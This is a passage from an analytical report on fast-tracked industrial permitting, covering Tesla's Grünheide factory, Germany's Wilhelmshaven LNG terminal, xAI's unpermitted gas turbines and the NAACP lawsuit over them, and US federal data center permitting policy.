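Tesla had a strong reason to write this. Its early-start permits allowed only tests, so if the plant had been ready for ordinary production in January, the company might have been operating illegally. Some details still support the claim. Tesla had joined far fewer than the 2,000 car bodies it was allowed, so the limit on test cars did not hold it back. But a company that can't sell its test cars has little reason to finish testing quickly. In early March, only 2,500 to 3,000 of a planned 12,000 people worked at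 the plant, mostly senior staff according to union sources. Tesla may have delayed hiring the rest because it did not know when it could put them to work.

The true wait was probably between zero and five months, with two or three a reasonable guess. This fits the two to five months left over from the comparison with Texas, though both figures are rough. Part of the wait came from Tesla's decision to add the battery plant.

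The early-start permits under Section 8a saved Tesla much more time than it lost waiting for the final permit. If Tesla had waited until March 2022 to clear the forest, and had then needed 20 months as in Texas, it would have delivered its first German cars around November 2023. The early-start permits therefore brought the opening forward by up to 20 months. The true figure is lower if Tesla, unable to build early, would have submitted a complete application sooner and changed it less often.

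Steinbach gave the same explanation when he praised Tesla as an investor "ready to go comprehensively into risk." Section 8a is open to every applicant, but it helps rich and confident builders most. A smaller company could not have built a €5 billion factory that the state might order it to demolish, and its bank would probably have refused to lend the money.

Germany made early starts easier in July 2024. A builder on an existing industrial site no longer has to show that the agency will probably approve the whole project, and the agency looks only at the effects of the early work. Tesla nevertheless waited 19 months for the first partial permit for its next project at Grünheide, an expansion of the plant. Unlike an early-start permit, a partial permit gives final approval to one stage of the work. Tesla applied on March 15, 2023, according to its *Genehmigungsverfahren nach dem Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz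 (BImSchG)* (2023), and received the permit on October 15, 2024, according to Landesamt für Umwelt's *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2024).

### Who bore the cost in Grünheide

Tesla carried the financial risk of a permit refusal and paid to replace the forest. By March 2022 it had cleared 164 of the 312 hectares it had applied to clear. It had to plant about 318 hectares of new forest elsewhere and improve another 319. It also moved bats, reptiles and ants' nests off the site.

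A survey in February 2020 found that 82 percent of Brandenburg's residents favored the factory, and the Green Party and major environmental organizations also supported it. The people who lived closest had more to lose, because the jobs and taxes benefited the whole state while the traffic, noise and pressure on the water supply fell on a few towns. Frank Gersdorf, who lived about 800 meters away and spoke for a citizens' group, told a magazine that the project would destroy nature and people's livelihoods there.

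### Wilhelmshaven's gas terminal, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine eight days before Tesla received its permit. Germany had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia in 2021, and it had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. On February 27, 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the country would build two. The first, at the North Sea port of Wilhelmshaven, opened on December 17, less than ten months later.

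The government wrote the LNG Acceleration Act specifically for these projects. It took effect on June 1, 2022, and changed the usual procedure in several ways.

| Step | Usual procedure | Under the 2022 act |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment | Required for large projects | Dropped for floating terminals if a faster approval would help avert a gas shortage |
| Public access to documents | One month | One week, if no assessment was needed |
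| Objections after that | A few weeks | One more week |
| Lawsuits | Start in a lower court | Go straight to the Federal Administrative Court |
| Effect of an objection | Can suspend the permit unless officials order otherwise | Does not suspend it |

The terminal still needed its permits, including one for discharging water into the sea. The act waived one requirement and sped up approval of the rest. It also declared the terminals in the overriding public interest, which made it easier for officials to approve harm to nature that they might otherwise have refused.

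Workers drove the first pile at Wilhelmshaven on May 5, almost four weeks before the act took effect, and finished the jetty 194 days later, on November 15. The government often repeated the 194-day figure, but like Tesla's 168 days in Shanghai, it covers only part of the job. The ship that turns the liquid back into gas arrived in mid-December, and the terminal began supplying the grid a few days after it opened.

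The terminal was built quickly partly because it needed little construction. The government chartered a ship built in 2018, *Höegh Esperanza*, to serve as the terminal. The builders extended an existing jetty, and a pipeline company laid about 26 kilometers of pipe to the gas network. Engineers already knew the site because the energy company Uniper had planned a terminal there a few years earlier, then dropped it for lack of customers. A land-based terminal, with storage tanks and a processing plant, would have taken years to build under any law.

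Construction began without the act, since German law already let an agency allow an early start before completing an environmental assessment. The act mattered more at the end, because a terminal needs final approval to operate. A review as long as Tesla's, starting in May 2022, would have lasted until the summer of 2024. Tesla's repeated changes make that an extreme case, but even a nine-month review, the time from the opening of Tesla's procedure to the end of its first hearing, would have kept the terminal closed until after the coldest part of the winter.

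Germany acted because its leaders feared running out of gas. Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June, cut them again in July and stopped them at the end of August. A shortage could have shut factories and forced the government to ration gas that winter. Few officials wanted to defend a year of review, and opponents had little public support for a delay. The government also extended the approach to other industries. BMUV's *Vierzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes*, a draft from later in 2022, proposed a special early-start rule for a gas shortage.

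Taxpayers paid for chartered ships at a time of very high demand, and the terminal may also have harmed the sea. Environmental Action Germany, a campaign group, objected that pile driving could harm porpoises. It later fought the terminal's discharge of water treated with chlorine, which keeps mussels and barnacles from growing in the pipes. Without an environmental assessment, the public had less information to judge either complaint before the terminal opened.

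The same law applied to a second floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven. The government had wanted it for the winter of 2023–24, but it didn't begin operating until 2025. By then gas prices had fallen far below their 2022 peak and Germany had found other suppliers, so a late opening no longer threatened the supply of gas for heating.

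## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven, 2024–2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran its data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, on gas turbines that had no air permits. No legislature changed the law for xAI the way Germany's parliament did before the Wilhelmshaven terminal opened. Instead, regulators in Tennessee and Mississippi accepted that temporary turbines could operate without permits. In October 2026, more than two years after the first turbines arrived, a federal judge ruled that the ones in Mississippi did not qualify for the exemption the state had given them.

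Much of the detailed record comes from xAI's opponents. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and Earthjustice, two nonprofit legal groups, represent the NAACP in a citizen suit over the Mississippi turbines. Their dates and counts are probably reliable because they are based on records requests, aerial photographs and emails from xAI's consultants. Their estimates of harm are more open to dispute. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, but the court case is still under the old name.

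### Why the turbines came on trailers

An xAI subsidiary began leasing a site in southwest Memphis in March 2024. By August, sixteen gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering the data center there, Colossus 1, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

The grid could not deliver that much new power in five months. A conventional gas plant would also have taken too long, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the wait for a large turbine at two to three years or more. Smaller turbines on flatbed trailers can be delivered and running within weeks. xAI could install computers faster than a utility could connect them, so electricity limited how soon the data center could open. The trailer-mounted turbines removed that limit, and the air permit became the next possible cause of delay.

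The Clean Air Act treats cars, trucks, trains and construction machines as mobile sources and controls them mainly through standards for new engines. Power plants and factories are stationary sources, and large ones need a permit before construction. xAI argued that a turbine on a trailer is mobile, and regulators added that one due to leave within a year is only temporary.

Federal rules give this argument some support. They treat many portable engines, such as a generator on a building site, as mobile if the engine stays in one place for less than twelve months. But they exclude any engine that must meet the federal performance standards for new stationary sources, and those standards cover gas turbines. The standards define a turbine as stationary if it does not move while running, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability."

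The NAACP also cites the turbines' size and the work done to install them as signs that xAI meant to stay. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports the NAACP's claim that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long. In Mississippi, workers laid concrete pads for the turbines, put up exhaust stacks about three stories high and installed at least ten transformers. The installation work is weaker evidence than it looks, because xAI was planning a permanent gas plant on the same land and may have intended some of the work for that plant.

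### Memphis: a year without a permit

Most of these dates come from SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 5, 2024 | The local chamber of commerce announces the data center; turbines start arriving soon afterward |
| August 2024 | The county tells SELC it has no permits on file for the turbines |
| January 2025 | xAI applies for a permit for 15 turbines |
| April 9, 2025 | Aerial photographs show 35 turbines |
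| June 17, 2025 | The NAACP gives 60 days' notice of a citizen suit |
| July 2, 2025 | The county grants the permit for 15 turbines |
| July 16, 2025 | The NAACP and a local group appeal |
| December 15, 2025 | The air pollution board dismisses the appeals as moot |

SELC says local officials negotiated with xAI in private for months before the announcement and told the public little about how the company would power the site. Neighbors were the first to notice the turbines. In a letter, SELC urged the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, to investigate, but the turbines kept running.

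By the end of March 2025, the turbines' capacity had reached about 421 megawatts, four times its level in August 2024. When the aerial photographs came out, Mayor Paul Young said only 15 of the 35 turbines were operating. Thermal images taken two weeks later showed more than 30 of them running. Hundreds of people attended the county's meeting on the permit the next day, and everyone who commented opposed it.

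xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP's notice, so the threat of a lawsuit did in weeks what ten months of letters had not. The permit that followed limits the remaining site to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, the gases that help form smog. SELC complains that the county ignored the earlier operation and adopted a policy that any company may run turbines without a permit if they are temporary.

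The county took about six months to decide on the permit. If xAI had applied when it announced the project and waited for approval, it would have had the permit around the end of 2024. On that estimate, non-enforcement saved xAI about six months at Colossus 1, or less if enough grid power arrived in the meantime. Non-enforcement also let xAI run about twice as many turbines as the county eventually allowed.

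A case is moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. Several board members had serious doubts about the county's decisions, according to SELC, but the board dismissed the appeals without ruling on whether the turbines had needed permits. A company can end this kind of challenge by removing the equipment, even after running it for a year.

On January 9, 2026, less than four weeks after the board's vote, the EPA revised its performance standards for new turbines. According to SELC, the agency stated in the revision that even portable or temporary turbines require permits, contradicting the county, the chamber of commerce and the mayor. The statement helped the NAACP's legal argument, but turbines were still running at xAI's second site nearly two weeks later, when the news site Floodlight filmed them with a thermal camera, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution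 from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. When the NAACP sued in April, neither the EPA nor the state had brought a case.

### Across the state line

The second site is in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2, a larger xAI data center on the Tennessee side of the border. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the land on July 16, 2025, the day the Memphis groups filed their appeal. From there xAI could power the Tennessee data center while Mississippi decided whether the turbines needed permits. The site was also a sensible choice because it had held a power plant before, so the purchase does not prove that xAI was looking for an easier regulator.

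On July 25 Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, emailed the state to say the company believed it could run turbines there without permits. The state agreed four days later. The exemption required the turbines to be both mobile and temporary. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *MDEQ Determination Letter on Portable Gas Combustion Turbines* (2025) called them "mobile" because each would stay on its trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within twelve months.

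The county had let the Memphis turbines run without a written decision, whereas Mississippi issued a letter that was in effect a waiver. The first three turbines were on the Southaven site by August 1, three days after the letter, and the number then grew quickly. The first three counts below come from the NAACP's complaint. The fourth comes from Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which repeats local reporting on court filings, and the last is from Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

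| Date | Turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 |
| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

Neighbors began complaining about the noise in November 2025. According to SELC, that was the first public sign that the turbines were running, three months after the first ones arrived. People would have learned about the turbines before construction from a permit application.

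xAI did apply for a permit for a different set of turbines. On January 14, 2026 it asked to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same land. The state held a hearing on February 17, where nobody spoke in favor during three hours of comments, according to SELC. It granted the permit on March 10, 55 days after the application. Jenner & Block's usual figure for such permits is a year or more. The complaint cites emails between federal and state staff that mention a "rush to get this permit finalized" and a "directive from my upper management."

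The 55 days exclude the work done before the application, as did the short permit times Shanghai advertised. The state's July 2025 letter mentioned a separate MZX Tech project on the site, so officials knew something of xAI's plans at least five months before it applied. Even so, 55 days is very fast for a 1,200-megawatt plant.

Opponents appealed in April. They objected to the state's pollution data, and the NAACP (2026) complained that officials had made the decision on an election day, at a meeting nearly three hours from Southaven. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board heard the appeal on November 9 and 10 and upheld the permit.

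The permit does not cover the trailer-mounted turbines, which are different models. It allows the permanent plant to emit about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The 27 turbines in the complaint have less than half the plant's capacity but could emit about 1,700 tons a year, roughly ten times as much per megawatt.

On July 30, 2026, two days before the first turbines had been in Southaven for a year, the state and the company agreed on a schedule for removing all 69. Most must stop running within twelve months of arriving, but the state let 13 of the smaller ones run until December 31, 2026, up to five months past that limit. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* says that these 13 could meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit, and that the state was using its discretion to keep treating them as mobile.

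The extension makes the state's original argument harder to defend, because the July 2025 letter had exempted only turbines that would leave within a year. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* reports that the groups complained the order allows another year of illegal pollution. The company presented the order as proof of good intentions, saying "We care deeply about being good neighbors," according to PC Gamer's *SpaceXAI pats itself on the back for removing temporary turbines in Memphis*.

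### What the neighbors breathe

People live about half a mile from the Southaven plant. Nine schools and at least ten churches are within three miles, according to the complaint. About 39 percent of residents in Southaven and more than half in neighboring Horn Lake are Black.

One NAACP member, a nurse who rents a house less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple five and a half miles away invite relatives less often because one of their mothers has asthma. In Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, a resident describes giving up a plan to stay in the same apartment while saving for a house and children. The noise and the changed plans are harms in themselves, though these accounts don't prove that the turbines made anyone ill.

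The complaint estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. By October 2026 the plant had grown, and Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put its potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Actual emissions are lower when turbines are idle or run below full power.

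xAI installed some pollution controls without a permit. By January it had fitted, or was fitting, the 14 smaller turbines with equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust with a catalyst. The other 13 had only water injection, which cools the flame so that less of the gas forms. The NAACP argues that the controls a permit requires could cut nitrogen oxides from those 13 by 90 percent or more. It also points out that xAI could switch off voluntary controls whenever it liked.

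In a brief to a federal appeals court in October, xAI replied that the Memphis and Southaven area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It said monitors and expert modeling showed the turbines had caused no violations and would not cause any.

The NAACP agrees that the county officially meets the standards, and one of its claims depends on that status. It also argues that local monitors have recorded too much ozone for several years. Both can be true because an area's official status changes only when regulators revise it. But according to the complaint, high-ozone days in Southaven's county began increasing in 2019, long before xAI arrived. The turbines therefore cannot be the original cause, though they may have made the problem worse.

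SELC cites two studies. The first, which *TIME* reported in August 2025, used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 percent after xAI began operating in Memphis, with peaks in late 2024. A rise that small could also come from weather or traffic, which a before-and-after comparison does not rule out. The second, a modeling study by Empower Analytics, estimated that fine particles from the plant would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. SELC, which opposed the permit, released this study the day before the permit hearing. It covered the 41 turbines xAI was planning, so it provides little evidence about the trailer-mounted ones.

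Better evidence is lacking partly because xAI skipped the permit process, including air modeling that the public could have checked before construction. In Southaven, both sides produced their modeling for the court case after the turbines were running.

The benefits were spread over a wider area than the noise. Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* quotes Governor Tate Reeves, who defended the turbines on the grounds that xAI was investing $20 billion in Mississippi data centers, which would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising. The Memphis city council voted in August 2025 to spend a quarter of the city's tax revenue from xAI on the neighborhoods closest to the company's sites.

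### NAACP v. X.AI

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026. They make three claims.

- The companies built and ran a stationary source without the state permits that federal law requires Mississippi to enforce.
- The plant is a major source, since it could emit far more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it has neither the federal preconstruction permit nor the best available controls.
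- It could emit more than 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, which makes it a major source of hazardous pollution as well, and the companies have not met the limits, testing and reporting rules that follow from that.

They want the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, order better controls and impose penalties. On May 6 they asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continued.

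xAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that mobile turbines need no permits, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits like this one are unconstitutional.

On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join any citizen suit. The department argued that because a plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered, the government could drop this one even if the NAACP objected. It also argued that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, and that a private group should not be able to seek penalties payable to the Treasury against the government's wishes.

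In a declaration filed with the motion, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security." He wrote that Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, noted that the filing revealed this use of Grok. Mississippi also sided with xAI and warned of an "immediate and substantial disruption" to its economy.

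The government's lawyers told the judge that a court could not review the reasons for their request. They did not rest it on the turbines being legal, or even on the military argument. If they were right, a president could end a citizen suit against any favored company. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, observed that a ruling for the NAACP would instead confirm that private groups can sometimes sue even after a state agency has approved a company's actions.

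Judge Debra Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. By September 18 she had not ruled in writing on the government's motion, and the government treated this as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit. xAI supported the appeal and asked for the case to be paused in the meantime, but the Fifth Circuit declined to pause it. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that Brown later called the appeal premature.

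On October 19 Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the case. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would give the government that power.

On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air plan. She also held that the NAACP could sue and that citizen suits do not take over the president's power, because the plaintiffs act in their own name and seek to redress harm to themselves. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) adds that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but did not consider herself bound by that view.

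The ruling took away most of the protection that the state's letter had seemed to give xAI. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes the ruling as a finding that xAI had likely violated state air rules. Such a finding goes further than the judge needed to go at this stage, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true. xAI can still contest those facts, and the Fifth Circuit could take a different view of the law.

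| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can the government end the suit by itself? | Decided: no |
| Can the NAACP sue? | Decided: yes |
| Do the turbines count as mobile sources in Mississippi? | Decided: no |
| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | Alleged, not decided |
| Did the turbines harm people's health or break air-quality limits? | Alleged; xAI denies it |
| Must xAI pay penalties? | Not decided |
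| Must the turbines stop before a trial? | No ruling; Earthjustice's case page lists nothing after October 30 |

### What a violation costs, and what a delay costs

The maximum penalty is $124,426 for each day of each violation. The total over a year depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| What the court counts | Maximum for one year |
|---|---|
| One violation a day for the whole plant | $45 million |
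| One a day for each of the three claims | $136 million |
| One a day for each of 27 turbines | $1.2 billion |
| Three a day for each of 27 turbines | $3.7 billion |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $550 million. The 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts. At that rate, if all of their power reached a data center that would otherwise have stood idle, starting a year earlier was worth about $2.7 billion. That is about sixty times the maximum penalty for one violation a day, and more than twice the maximum for 27 a day.

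This probably overstates xAI's gain, because some turbines would have stood in reserve and the estimate is for a typical data center, not xAI's. If the gain were half as large, about $1.4 billion, it would still slightly exceed the penalty for 27 turbines. A court could make the year unprofitable only by counting several violations for each turbine and imposing the maximum penalty for each violation.

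The comparison also depends on how long a permit would have taken. Running turbines without one saves only the time xAI would have spent waiting for it, while penalties can accumulate for as long as the turbines run. By the $2.7 billion figure, a year of maximum penalties for 27 turbines would exceed the gain if xAI could have gotten its permit in less than about five and a half months. Mississippi approved the permanent plant in 55 days. If it had handled the temporary turbines as quickly, waiting would have cost xAI about $410 million, a third of that maximum penalty. If a permit had taken the usual year or more, xAI would have been much better off financially ignoring the requirement.

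A faster permit office therefore makes the law easier to enforce. But if xAI expected a court to count one violation a day, faster permits would not have been enough in this case, because even a 55-day wait costs nine times as much as a full year of penalties at that rate.

Courts rarely have reason to impose the maximum penalty. Under the Clean Air Act, they must consider a violator's good faith, the seriousness of the violation and the money it made by not complying. The state's letter supports xAI's claim to good faith, at least for the months before the EPA's statement, but the profit from starting early counts against the company. A company also has to allow for the chance that nobody will sue. xAI ran turbines in Memphis for a year, and SELC's history of the dispute mentions no penalty for doing so.

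State fines are smaller still. Mississippi regulators said in November the company could face $6.1 million in fines for alleged water permit violations in Southaven, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). By the estimate above, 495 megawatts of computing is worth more than $6.1 million a day.

An injunction would cost xAI far more than a fine. The company told the Fifth Circuit that Grok "would effectively cease to function" without the turbines and that it would lose billions of dollars. It said the site also supports other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The military evidence may matter more to the injunction decision than it did to the motion to dismiss, because the judge has to weigh the public interest.

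The longer an injunction takes, the less it helps the neighbors. xAI expects to finish the permanent plant in early 2027 and had removed nearly a dozen of the temporary turbines by mid-October. If the judge rules after the rest are gone, there will be none left to shut down, as happened in Memphis. She could still impose penalties for the time they ran, but by then the turbines would have powered Colossus 2 for well over a year.

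## Federal fast-tracking of data centers and local votes against them, 2025–2026

The Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines was part of a wider federal effort to help companies build data centers. Since the middle of 2025, the Trump administration has offered builders federal land, shortened environmental reviews, and begun to loosen air rules. Meanwhile, New York and Texas paused approvals for large data centers, cities imposed their own bans, and voters backed tighter controls in almost every local referendum on data centers.

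### Executive Order 14318

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, published as the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also covers the equipment they depend on, such as gas turbines, transformers, power lines and chips, and the factories that make it. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects.

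| Subject | What the order tells agencies to do |
|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | Use existing categorical exclusions for these projects and write new ones |
| Projects with federal money | Presume that aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger a review |
| Permits from several agencies | Put projects on a shared, published schedule under a 2015 law known as FAST-41 |
| Air, water and toxic-waste rules | Rewrite those that affect qualifying projects (EPA) |
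| Endangered species | Hold one consultation to cover ten years of common construction work at the chosen federal sites |
| Wetlands and rivers | Consider a single nationwide permit for this kind of work |
| Land | Offer sites owned by the Interior and Energy departments, and lease land on military bases |

The rule on federal money could matter a great deal to companies that borrow from the government. If a company borrowed $2 billion from the government to build a $5 billion data center, agencies would presume that the loan did not make the project a federal action. The rule matters less to a company that builds on private land with its own money. That company's main obstacles are the air permit, the grid connection and local zoning, and the order can change only the federal part of those.

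The order offers equipment factories quicker reviews and possibly loans, grants or tax breaks, but these measures take years to increase turbine production. It does not use the priority ratings that IFP recommended.

The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named four of its properties as data center sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department had started looking for sites that spring, so the order was only partly responsible. At Oak Ridge the government could offer land quickly because the Manhattan District had taken it by eminent domain in the 1940s. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases.

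None of this could have produced a finished frontier data center by late 2026. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that one takes 18 to 24 months to build, so crews that broke ground on the day of the order would finish between January and July 2027. Even then, the order's effect will be difficult to measure, because the order does not require anyone to count the projects it speeds up. The federal permitting council may list qualifying projects on a public dashboard, but a listed project might have gone ahead without the order.

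### The Seven County ruling

Two months before the order, the Supreme Court had made federal environmental reviews easier to defend. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that regulates railways had approved it after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because it found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil it carried.

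On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, three of them for narrower reasons. The majority told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much to study. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. It said a judge should cancel an approval over a flawed review only if there is some reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

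The ruling should help a data center on federal land in two ways. The agency can write a shorter review because it has less need to guard against every possible objection. For example, it probably would not have to study the distant wells that supply gas to the site's turbines, although it would have a harder time treating turbines built to power the data center as a separate project. Opponents are also less likely to win in court, and so less likely to delay construction by suing.

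Nobody can list the data centers built because of *Seven County*, since the ruling approves no project itself and much of its benefit comes from lawsuits that opponents decide not to file. The ruling applies only to NEPA, so it gave xAI no defense when the NAACP sued the company under the Clean Air Act, and it does not bind New York when the state reviews data centers under its own environmental law.

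### Building before the air permit

The EPA already lets companies build more while they wait for a major air permit, though so far only through guidance. According to *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, guidance issued on September 2, 2025 lets developers put up a building's "core and shell," including its foundations, steel frame and outside walls. They still may not start building the polluting units themselves.

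In May, the EPA (2026) announced a proposal to write this approach into its regulations and allow work closer to the polluting equipment, such as installing certain cement pads, wiring and pipes. The agency had planned to propose the rule by January and finish it by September. It missed both dates, so builders have only the 2025 guidance for now.

Jackson Walker expects the guidance to save some projects months. It would save little time on projects where the turbines are the last thing to arrive. No public count exists of the data centers that have started this way, and one would be hard to compile because the guidance lets developers do this part of the work without a permit from air regulators.

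The EPA is changing several other rules too. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that the agency issued guidance in the summer that power plants with no grid connection are generally exempt from its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. More data centers now use such plants. The EPA has also proposed dropping the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources, which would leave states to decide how much notice neighbors get.

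That second change would give builders another reason to stay just under the threshold for a major permit. A permit for VoltaGrid, a company that supplies power to data centers, limits one Texas project to 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50. In July, three environmental and consumer groups gave notice that they intended to sue, alleging that companies are dividing projects or setting artificial limits to avoid the stricter permit.

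The EPA may also reconsider turbines like xAI's. Its January 2026 rule, which SELC cited against the Memphis turbines, excluded portable turbines, but only if the agency later wrote "nonroad" standards for them. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Harder that senior EPA officials had described a hasty effort to write those standards. If the EPA adopts them, other companies might lawfully do what a judge has found Mississippi had no basis to allow. The change could also restrict states, which the Clean Air Act generally bars from setting their own emission standards for new nonroad engines, though they can still limit the engines' use.

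Michael Gerrard, who founded a climate law center at Columbia University, called Trump's approach "a wholesale bypass of environmental law." The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that fast construction and strong environmental safeguards are compatible. Neither description fits all the changes so far. Letting a company build walls early adds no pollution by itself, but exempting a power plant from an emissions program or letting a state shorten public notice removes an existing protection.

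### Proposals for special zones

AI companies and think tanks have asked the government to go beyond these separate changes and pick places where a builder could get land, power and permits together, much as Tesla did in Lingang.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | AI Economic Zones | Data centers on leased federal land | Special Compute Zones |
| Main government partner | States and cities | Defense and Energy departments | White House and federal agencies |
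| What builders get | Faster state and local approvals | Freedom from local zoning; faster federal reviews; help with power lines | Faster permits, financing and equipment |
| What builders give | Computing power, training and research for the region | Payment for transmission upgrades | Much stronger security |

Goetzel, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, describes OpenAI's late-2024 proposal as a trade between a company and a region. Officials would speed up approvals, and OpenAI would share computing power with local universities, support community colleges and let the region choose related industries to develop. Goetzel warns that the region would also take on the risks of a rushed review and a strained grid, and might tie itself to a company that later loses to competitors.

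A region should bargain before construction starts, because it loses much of its bargaining power once it issues permits, and the local benefits shrink after construction. Goetzel cites a 2017 US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a typical large data center supports 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 a year afterward, while state and local taxes fall from $9.9 million to $1.1 million a year. These figures are out of date because AI data centers are now far larger, but the benefits probably still drop after construction.

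Anthropic's plan would avoid bargaining with local governments altogether by putting data centers on federal land. It argues that state and local zoning can take years and is among the most common reasons energy projects fail, and that the federal government has few ways to speed it up. On federal land, a builder would need a NEPA review instead of local zoning approval, and the federal government can speed up that review. Agencies could review data centers in general before anyone picked a site, then reuse that review for each project. The plan favors western states, where the federal government owns a lot of land suitable for solar and geothermal power.

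The paper estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and that the largest training sites would need 5 gigawatts each. To run such a site by 2028, a company would have to obtain its preconstruction approvals by 2026. According to the paper, construction permits in China typically take three to six months because the national government limits how long cities may spend on them, and many officials also skip environmental reviews or fail to enforce the rules. Anthropic does not recommend copying that. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would benefit from faster construction, since it wants to buy the kind of capacity it says the country needs.

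IFP proposes offering AI companies faster permits in exchange for better security. It argues that the companies spend too little on protecting their models from foreign governments because they are racing one another, and a company that stops to build stronger defenses may fall behind. The whole country would lose if China stole an advanced model, but the company that prevented the theft would bear the cost alone. Under the proposal, the government would help finance and speed up power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to secure their staff, supply chains, hardware and networks against the most capable state hackers, with government help.

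If the cost of delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated grows in proportion to a data center's size, saving six months would be worth nearly $14 billion to the builder of a 5-gigawatt cluster. A company could spend billions on security to save that time and still gain from the trade. But faster permits would save that time only if permits were what delayed the cluster, and IFP itself notes that the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

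The government would also need a way to enforce the bargain after the cluster opened. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories and lets the Commerce Department take money back from companies that break its security conditions. Shanghai similarly kept the right to reclaim Tesla's land. The benefit of a faster permit is harder to take back, because the company has already saved the time.

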